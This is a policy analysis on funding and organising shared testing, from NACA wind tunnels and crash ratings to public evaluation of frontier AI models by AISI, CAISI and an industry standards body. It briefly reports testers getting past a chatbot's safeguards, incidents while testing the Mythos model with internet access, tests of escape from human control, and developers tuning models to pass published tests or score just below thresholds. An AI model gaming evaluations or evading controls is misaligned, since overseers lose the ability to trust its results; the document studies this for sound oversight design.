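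NACA's most famous result was a cowling, a cover for aircraft engines that reduced drag without overheating the engine. NACA began the tests in 1927, sent plans to manufacturers within months, published its results in 1928 and chose not to patent the design. It had predicted a 60 percent cut in drag and a 14 percent increase in speed, and a record-breaking Lockheed flight in 1929 confirmed this. Manufacturers around the world adopted the design, and even the smallest could do so without renting a wind tunnel.

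In the 1920s, NACA generally refused companies' requests to test their own aircraft because the tests took time from research that would help everyone. From 1931, it accepted these requests from American companies if no one else had the necessary equipment. The company had to supply a model and deposit the estimated cost plus a fee of 100 percent, so a $10,000 test required a $20,000 deposit. NACA could publish the results if it thought this was in the national interest.

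NASA's history concludes that this policy favoured large manufacturers over small ones and newcomers, "however unconsciously". More than one employee thought Boeing and Martin, another large manufacturer, were using the laboratory for work the rules didn't allow. NACA's annual conferences had a similar bias, because visitors heard results months before publication and only some companies could afford to send someone.

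After the Second World War, manufacturers wanted supersonic tunnels but were unable or unwilling to pay for them. NACA and the Army Air Forces had rival plans, and a panel led by an aircraft company executive combined them by giving nearly everyone what they had asked for. An engineering firm estimated the cost at more than $3 billion. In 1949, Congress authorised less than a tenth of that, including $136 million for tunnels at NACA's laboratories. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, government staff still run these tunnels, which "shall be available primarily to industry".

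By then, industry executives held three seats on NACA's main committee, up from none. Vannevar Bush, a former chairman, worried that the public would see them as representing their employers. A public AI laboratory could face the same problem, because its board could include people from established developers but not from companies that have yet to be founded.

NACA's wind tunnels probably made flying safer, since the agency used them to study problems such as spins, but their effect is hard to separate from that of better engines, pilot training and air traffic control.

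### Who should pay for an idle tunnel?

Under the rules in force until 2008, a company applied by letter and then met NASA staff to explain why it needed that particular tunnel. It also had to analyse any hazards its model might create. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) set a fee that covered all of NASA's direct and indirect costs, and gave the company ownership of the final results. A company that cancelled with less than 60 days' notice had to pay for the idle time if NASA couldn't fill the slot. That term is presumably harder on a start-up whose first prototype is late than on a company with another model ready to test.

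The Code of Federal Regulations gave industry priority in the wind tunnels built under the 1949 plan and research priority in the others. NASA (2008) then removed these rules and left fees and priorities to its internal manuals, which it can change more easily.

Wind tunnel prices vary widely. According to Menzel's *Going with the Flow*, a test in NASA's National Transonic Facility costs $500,000 to $5 million. The facility uses liquid nitrogen to make the airflow around a small model behave as it would around a much larger aircraft, and its customers range from Boeing to drone companies. The University of Washington's *KWT Rate Guide 2024* lists its low-speed tunnel at $860 an hour with a nine-hour daily minimum, so ten days at the minimum would cost about $77,000.

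Even a $5 million test is less than 1 percent of the $800 million it can cost to develop a new business jet. The cheapest test at the NASA facility would take 5 percent of a drone company's $10 million budget. The company could do its early work in a university tunnel and pay for the better NASA facility only when its design was nearly final.

Charging users the full cost can ruin a facility when demand falls. If the laboratory in the earlier example lost half of its twenty users, the charge for each remaining user would rise from $800,000 to $1.3 million. More users would then leave, raising the charge again. RAND's *Do NASA’s Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* warned in 2004 that full-cost charging could cause underused facilities to collapse financially. About a third of NASA's 31 major facilities were underused. Yet NASA could run the 29 that RAND considered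 essential for about $130 million a year, less than 1 percent of its budget.

The 12-foot wind tunnel at NASA's Ames laboratory in California was first a bottleneck and later underused. The National Academies reported that American manufacturers did much of their low-speed testing in Europe while NASA refurbished the tunnel in the early 1990s. About a decade later, NASA decided to close it, along with two of the largest wind tunnels in the world. *Effect of the Proposed Closure of NASA's Subsonic Wind Tunnels* lists full-cost charging as one of the causes.

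Anton, Raman and colleagues (2009), in *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs for NASA's Aeronautics Test*, found that use of NASA's test facilities varied greatly from year to year, although the country still needed them. RAND recommended shared funding to keep essential facilities open in slow years. In the earlier example, taxpayers could pay the $10 million and each user the $300,000 that its own test costs. Small firms would gain most relative to their budgets, but the low price would also attract more users, so the government would have to pay for extra capacity or decide who goes first.

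### Crash tests for car buyers

A crash-test programme gives buyers a rating but can't stop a manufacturer from selling a car. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. It buys cars from dealers and pays for the tests, so even a small manufacturer gets a rating without paying. Euro NCAP, which published its first ratings in 1997, has the support of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and manufacturers can sponsor tests of their own models.

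Cars with better ratings seem to protect people better. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency found in 1994 that drivers wearing seat belts were 20 to 25 percent less likely to die in a head-on collision if their car had done well in the government's test than if it had done badly. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared injuries in the two cars involved in real collisions, which helps account for how violent each crash was. For severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but the risk of minor injuries hardly differed.

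In later data, the risk of death was 40 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Another analysis of 1,259 crashes that resembled the test found no significant relation between ratings and deaths or severe injuries. But its margins of error were so wide that some of the badly rated cars could have had twice the odds of a severe injury, so it doesn't seriously contradict the other results.

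It is harder to show that the ratings themselves saved lives. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, points out that all cars have become safer in recent decades and that little is known about how many cars on the road have each rating. New five-star cars made up only 2.5 percent of Europe's cars in 2013. If each replaced a two-star car and reduced the risk of death by 40 percent, deaths of people in cars would fall by about 1 percent a year. Manufacturers might have made the safety improvements behind that fall even without the ratings.

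Safety ratings can lead manufacturers to improve only the parts of a design that are tested. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing the front corner on the driver's side of each car into a barrier. Manufacturers responded by strengthening that corner. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did as well. AI developers could similarly train a model to pass a published safety test, so a public tester would have to keep some tests secret or change them often.

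A good rating can help an unknown manufacturer, as Leland's model of licensing predicts, but it doesn't guarantee sales. Qoros, a Chinese start-up, earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2013 but never sold many cars in Europe.

### From one insurers' laboratory to many competitors

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when new electrical wiring was causing fires. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, started with two employees and $350 of equipment, roughly $13,000 in today's money. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* names the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as his backers.

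Insurers had reason to want accurate results, because they paid for the damage when a faulty product caused a fire. A manufacturer that pays for its own test would rather pass than get an accurate result. UL came to depend on manufacturers' fees, but its reputation gave it a reason to stay strict, because its mark would soon be worthless if it appeared on dangerous products.

UL's success also gave it power over the market. American workplace safety rules used to name UL and one other laboratory as approved testers for certain equipment. A smaller rival, MET Laboratories, sued the government, and in 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began letting any qualified laboratory apply for recognition. MET was the first to be recognised, and about 20 organisations now are. UL needs recognition too, and OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* for UL covers only the kinds of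 testing that the agency has checked.

Manufacturers pay the laboratories, and the laboratories pay OSHA to supervise them. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2000) introduced these supervision fees. A small manufacturer that faces a long queue or a high price at one laboratory can now go to another. However, the laboratories duplicate some of one another's equipment. Manufacturers can also look for the most lenient laboratory, though OSHA's checks are meant to prevent this.

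UL kept part of its advantage with customers after the testing market opened to competitors. Eurofins' *NRTL Standards* says many companies wrongly believe they need UL's approval, although OSHA accepts approval from several laboratories for the 39 types of product it covers. Eurofins competes with UL, but its claim is plausible because UL also helps write many of the standards its rivals test against.

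### Europe's shortage of medical device certifiers

In the European Union, companies need approval from private certifiers, called notified bodies, to sell all but the simplest medical devices. National governments authorise the certifiers, and each manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. Certifiers mostly review the manufacturer's evidence and inspect its factory, so the companies that use a certifier share its expertise more than its equipment.

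The EU passed a stricter law in 2017, after the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The law required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and every certifier to qualify again. Only about 20 certifiers had done so when the law took effect in May 2021, and most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. The certifiers expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, a pace of roughly 260 more each month. At that rate, they would have needed almost two years to process the applications they already had, even with no new ones.

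Small companies had the most trouble finding a certifier. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before for most devices. Between 15 and 30 percent of small and medium companies had no certifier. The association wanted the deadlines relaxed, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the Commission's figures also show a severe shortage.

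Some manufacturers withdrew products instead of paying to certify them again. Doctors who treat children with heart defects, among others, warned that they could lose specialised devices that sell too few units to recover the cost. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The shortage kept many older devices on sale under rules that the EU had judged too weak, while patients lost some useful products. It is still unclear whether the new law has made patients safer overall.

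The EU's mistake was to give certifiers much more work while temporarily reducing their number. Illinois could repeat it on a small scale when its AI audits become compulsory in January 2028. Only a few companies will need an auditor at first, so a queue as long as Europe's is unlikely. But a company that newly crosses the revenue threshold could struggle to find an auditor within the allowed 90 days. Illinois could extend that period for any company that has applied to an auditor and is waiting for a place.

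## Public and shared evaluation of AI models: what exists and how the options compare

Britain and the United States run public bodies that test some frontier models without charging the developers. The European Union has a small evaluation unit with legal powers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body of their own. These organisations differ widely in budget and in whether they need a developer's permission to test.

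### Public testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify the period the money covers.

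AISI has no regulatory power, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, which leading developers usually do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Anthropic gave AISI access to its Mythos model in April, when no other government body outside the United States had it. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI's testers also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem.

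AISI says it has privileged access to developers' methods, but The Star reports that companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. That may be necessary for weapons research, but other developers learn less as a result.

A public laboratory can also make mistakes with the models it holds. AISI suspended further tests of Mythos after incidents during its evaluations, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, and reported the matter to Britain's cyber security and data protection authorities. The incidents caused no real-world harm, but AISI acknowledged that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision.

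The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. It has testing agreements with five large or well-funded developers, but its leadership has been unstable. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for director because he once worked for Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. In June, a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), though Congress would still have to vote the money separately.

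The EU's AI Office can demand access to models and appoint outside experts, but it had only 36 evaluation staff this summer. The EU also helps pay for four networks of testing facilities, for AI in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Companies can use them to test products such as hospital robots or crop-monitoring systems under realistic conditions. These facilities could help the small specialised firms that face the EU's high-risk rules, but they were not designed to test whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

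California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe AI, and requires a detailed proposal by January 1, 2027. The work depends on funding from the legislature. The state has no similar plan for testers. Ziosi and her coauthors at Carnegie think California will also need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", of which a computing cluster would be only one part.

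### Shared tools and results

Much of the work of testing a model is the same whoever does it. AISI offers Inspect, free software that runs a model on tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week. At that rate, ten developers who each set up the same 20 benchmarks would spend 200 weeks of staff time on work that one group could do in 20. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, sharing this work would save each developer about $120,000.

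Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, does something similar for results. Hugging Face describes it as a standard format for recording how someone ran a test and what the results were, with programs that check the files and convert results from Inspect and other common testing software. Dozens of contributors have deposited results, which outsiders can use to check a published score without paying to run the test again.

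These tools help small developers most, since large ones can afford to build their own. But the savings are small compared with a $3.6 million testing programme, and a tester still needs some secret tasks of its own.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The industry's plan for a common testing body grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed that AI companies pay most of the cost of a new body under federal oversight. Developers would at first share frontier models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

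Under his proposal, benchmark scores would determine which models count as frontier, and start-ups and universities with weaker models would owe nothing. Benchmark scores track a model's danger more closely than its developer's revenue does. But a developer would have a reason to make its model score just below the threshold, which is harder to detect than a false revenue figure.

Hassabis's example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American brokerage firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House considered a similar arrangement for AI. The federal version stalled when a draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

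On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

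It is also undecided whether the proposed organization would test models itself. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that some working group members doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more tests of their own. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but their models could fall under the standards later. Some in the industry fear that the organization will become a barrier to entry, because competitors may have little say in the rules.

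Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the milder point that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complex certification process, while start-ups don't.

FINRA's critics say it is too lenient. Its former enforcement chief told reporters that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply, according to Kahn. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none. A consultancy found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, but it advises lawyers who sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding offenders.

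An industry body could require an expensive certificate from every developer yet be too lenient with members that break the rules. The SEC oversees FINRA, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. By contrast, a developer could leave the Standards Authority, and no public official could overrule a standard that suited only the Authority's founders. Including open-source developers on the board, as Hassabis suggested, would help only if they had enough votes to block such a standard.

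### Which tests need a public tester

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries to work out who should test advanced AI. Their answer depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to check a developer's claims.

In a black-box test, the tester can only send the model requests and read its replies. In a white-box test, the tester can also examine the model's parameters and internal calculations. A grey-box test gives the tester an intermediate level of access, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical white-box and grey-box tests. They would leave most black-box tests, and audits of a company's management and security, to private firms under public supervision.

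This division makes sense for competition as well as safety. Private firms can hire as demand grows, and several can compete on price for ordinary tests. The most sensitive work may have only a few qualified testers, and a private firm that held several developers' unreleased models would have great power over newcomers that needed its approval.

Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public employees for this work. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is closer to that number than the EU's unit of 36. But AISI also does research and advises ministers, so its size doesn't show how many people are needed for testing alone.

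### A budget for 20 models a year

CSIS counted about 18 models above the European compute threshold in May, so 20 models a year is a realistic workload for a testing facility. The budget below uses the test prices given earlier.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 people at $300,000 each, including offices and pensions | $15.0 million |
| Computing | Three sets of agent tests per model, at $410,000 a set | $24.6 million |
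| Outside red-teaming experts | $120,000 per model | $2.4 million |
| Novice uplift trials | Two a year at $1.9 million, each covering several models | $3.8 million |
| Human comparisons | Four new sets at $85,000 | $0.3 million |
| Security | Isolated computers, guarded rooms and outside checks | $3.9 million |
| Total | | $50.0 million |

The total is $2.5 million per model, a little more than half of AISI's yearly budget and five times CAISI's. The security figure is a guess, and the salary figures could be too low. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them turned down much higher pay from AI companies.

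Each set of agent tests costs as much as AISI's cyber suite at its higher token limit. One set would cover computer security, and the others might cover AI research and attempts to escape human control. Tokens account for nearly all of this cost. In METR's benchmark of AI research tasks, the chips the model uses for its experiments cost only $140 to $840 per pass, according to Hugging Face.

If developers let the facility use their models for free, its budget falls to about $25 million, a saving larger than the entire cost of its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are already giving up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is spending on it. But a testing body that relied on credits would need a contract that prevented a company from withdrawing them after a bad result.

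The computing bill could also rise quickly. Gundlach and colleagues' low estimate for the best models is that it triples in a year, in which case the facility would need about $99 million next year to run the same tests. It could save money by lowering the token limit, but AISI has warned against relying on tests with lower limits. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

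### How long developers would wait

The 50 staff include 24 testers in four teams of six, 14 people who design tests, six engineers, and six others who are managers, lawyers or security officers. A team spends six weeks on each model, with one week to prepare, four to test and one to write the report. In a working year of 45 weeks, the four teams could handle 30 models, so they would be idle a third of the time.

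As in the shared laboratory described earlier, spare capacity keeps the queue short. If requests arrive at random, a developer waits about a week on average for a free team. Cutting one team would save $1.8 million a year and raise the average wait to about seven weeks. The well-funded newcomer described earlier spends $300 million a year, so six more weeks would add about $35 million to that one company's spending before its first sale, more than ten times what the government would save.

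Even with enough staff, the facility can work only as fast as the developer's connection allows. To finish all three sets of agent tests in four weeks, it might need up to 24,000 tokens a second, day and night. A law or contract that guarantees access therefore has to specify the speed of that access as well as the date.

### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose the 20 models come from eight developers. Three large laboratories submit four models each, three mid-sized developers submit two each, and two newcomers submit one each. The newcomers are too small for the main American duties, but their models are above the European threshold.

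| Per developer | Large laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $60 billion | $3 billion | $50 million |
| Models tested | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal fee per model | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Equal fee as a share of revenue | 0.017% | 0.17% | 5% |
| Fee in proportion to revenue | $15.9 million | $793,000 | $13,000 |
| Full public funding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

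If fees are equal, the newcomer pays 300 times the share of its revenue that the large laboratory pays. However, the $2.5 million is still less than 1 percent of a $300 million development budget.

Full public funding removes that burden but gives most of the subsidy to companies that don't need it. The three large laboratories submit 12 of the 20 models, so they would receive $30 million of the $50 million, which would probably not change how any of them behaves. The best argument for paying anyway is that the tests protect the public, and $50 million is only about 15 cents per American.

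Revenue-based fees avoid the subsidy at almost no cost to newcomers. But the three large laboratories would then provide 95 percent of the facility's income, so if membership were voluntary and one of them left, the facility would lose nearly a third of its budget. A levy set by law would prevent this. New York already plans to charge large developers for part of its new AI office's running costs.

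A revenue levy needs two further rules, one defining which revenue counts and one discouraging excessive submissions. If the levy applied to total revenue, Google would pay mainly because of its advertising business. AI revenue would be a fairer base, though accountants could argue about what belongs in it. And because the levy doesn't depend on the number of models, a developer could fill the queue by submitting every minor version. A modest fee for each additional model, perhaps after the first one each year, would discourage that.

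### Comparing six designs

The table compares six ways of organising evaluation. It uses the $2.5 million programme and the newcomer with one model.

| Design | Cost to the newcomer | Independence | Capacity | Security of model access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an evaluator | $2.5 million or more | Weak, since the developer chooses and pays | Grows with demand if there are enough specialists | Several private firms need access | Fast for regular clients |
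| A public body tests without charge | No fee | Free of developers' money but exposed to politicians | Limited by its budget | One body to protect, with help from intelligence agencies | Depends on spare teams |
| A public body charges by revenue | About $13,000 | Good if a law sets the fees | Can grow with the industry | One body to protect, with help from intelligence agencies | Depends on spare teams |
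| Government supplies computing and tools | About $1.3 million | Weak, since the developer still runs the tests | Limited by the number of specialists | The model can stay with the developer | Fast |
| Industry runs a common body | Whatever the members decide | Weak without public oversight | Potentially large | Rivals must trust a body they jointly control | Members may get priority |
| Regulators accept one another's results | One bill instead of several | No better than that of the first tester | Frees staff for other models | Fewer bodies need access | Fast after the first test |

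The first design is the cheapest for governments and the worst for a newcomer. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares companies that fund their own evaluators to those that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator that reports bad results may lose the client. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, but the newcomer would still have to pay its share.

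Government computing, such as CalCompute might supply, would cover about half the cost of a safety evaluation. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the developer had used the computing well, so it is better suited to supporting university researchers and independent evaluators than to replacing an outside test.

Mutual recognition saves money only when a developer would otherwise have to repeat the same test. If Britain, the United States and the EU each required the $2.5 million programme, recognition would save the newcomer $5 million, or 1.7 percent of its development budget. Countries with small testing bodies would gain too, since they could concentrate on a subject such as biology and rely on other countries for the rest. But no regulator can sensibly accept results from a body that has stopped publishing them, which would currently rule out CAISI.

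A public body funded by revenue-based fees does best on cost and independence together, provided a law guarantees its income and its access to models. Nguyen and colleagues go further, proposing that only neutral sources fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutions and civil society groups would carry out the evaluations.

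Designing the tests is the most sensitive part of that plan and one of the cheapest. In the budget above, the 14 people who do this work cost $4.2 million, or about 8 percent of the total. A government that couldn't afford the whole facility could still pay for them and charge developers for the rest. Developers' money would then give them no influence over the standard, although the expertise they supply still might.

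### Politics, blind spots and weaker incentives

CAISI's recent history is the strongest argument against a public monopoly on testing. A government could delay the model of a company it dislikes, rush a favoured company's model through or suppress an awkward result. An AI company whose director knows the right officials would have an advantage that no exemption for small firms could offset. Congress could give the head of the testing body a fixed term, fund the body for several years at a time and require it to publish results by a deadline. These rules would make interference more visible, though a determined administration could still get around them. Private evaluators that are free to publish would be another check.

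Nguyen and colleagues point out that a facility with access to every leading laboratory's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They recommend deciding in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. Public ratings matter most for a new developer, since customers can't take a secret result into account when choosing a model.

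If one body runs all the tests, one mistake can affect every model. Suppose two evaluators each overlook a dangerous ability in one in five models that have it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it in one in 25. If they use the same tasks, software and token limits, the second may miss almost everything the first missed, so evaluators that share tools such as Inspect should still design different tests. The facility could pay another evaluator to design its own agent tests for four randomly chosen models a year. At the same computing cost, that would add about $5 million, a tenth of the budget.

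Free public testing could make developers less careful. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 80 percent of serious faults, and the facility catches 60 percent of the rest. Together they catch 92 percent. But if the developer starts to rely on the facility and tests less thoroughly, so that its own tests catch only 50 percent, the combined figure falls to 80 percent, and the public has paid $2.5 million for no improvement.

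The facility could therefore require each developer to submit its own test results before joining the queue, and publish how often the facility's evaluations found serious problems that the developer had missed. A small developer could submit results from a shorter set of tests, run with the shared tools. The facility could also charge for a second evaluation when a model fails the first. This fee, too, would have to rise with company size, because a flat $2.5 million would matter little to a laboratory with $60 billion in revenue.
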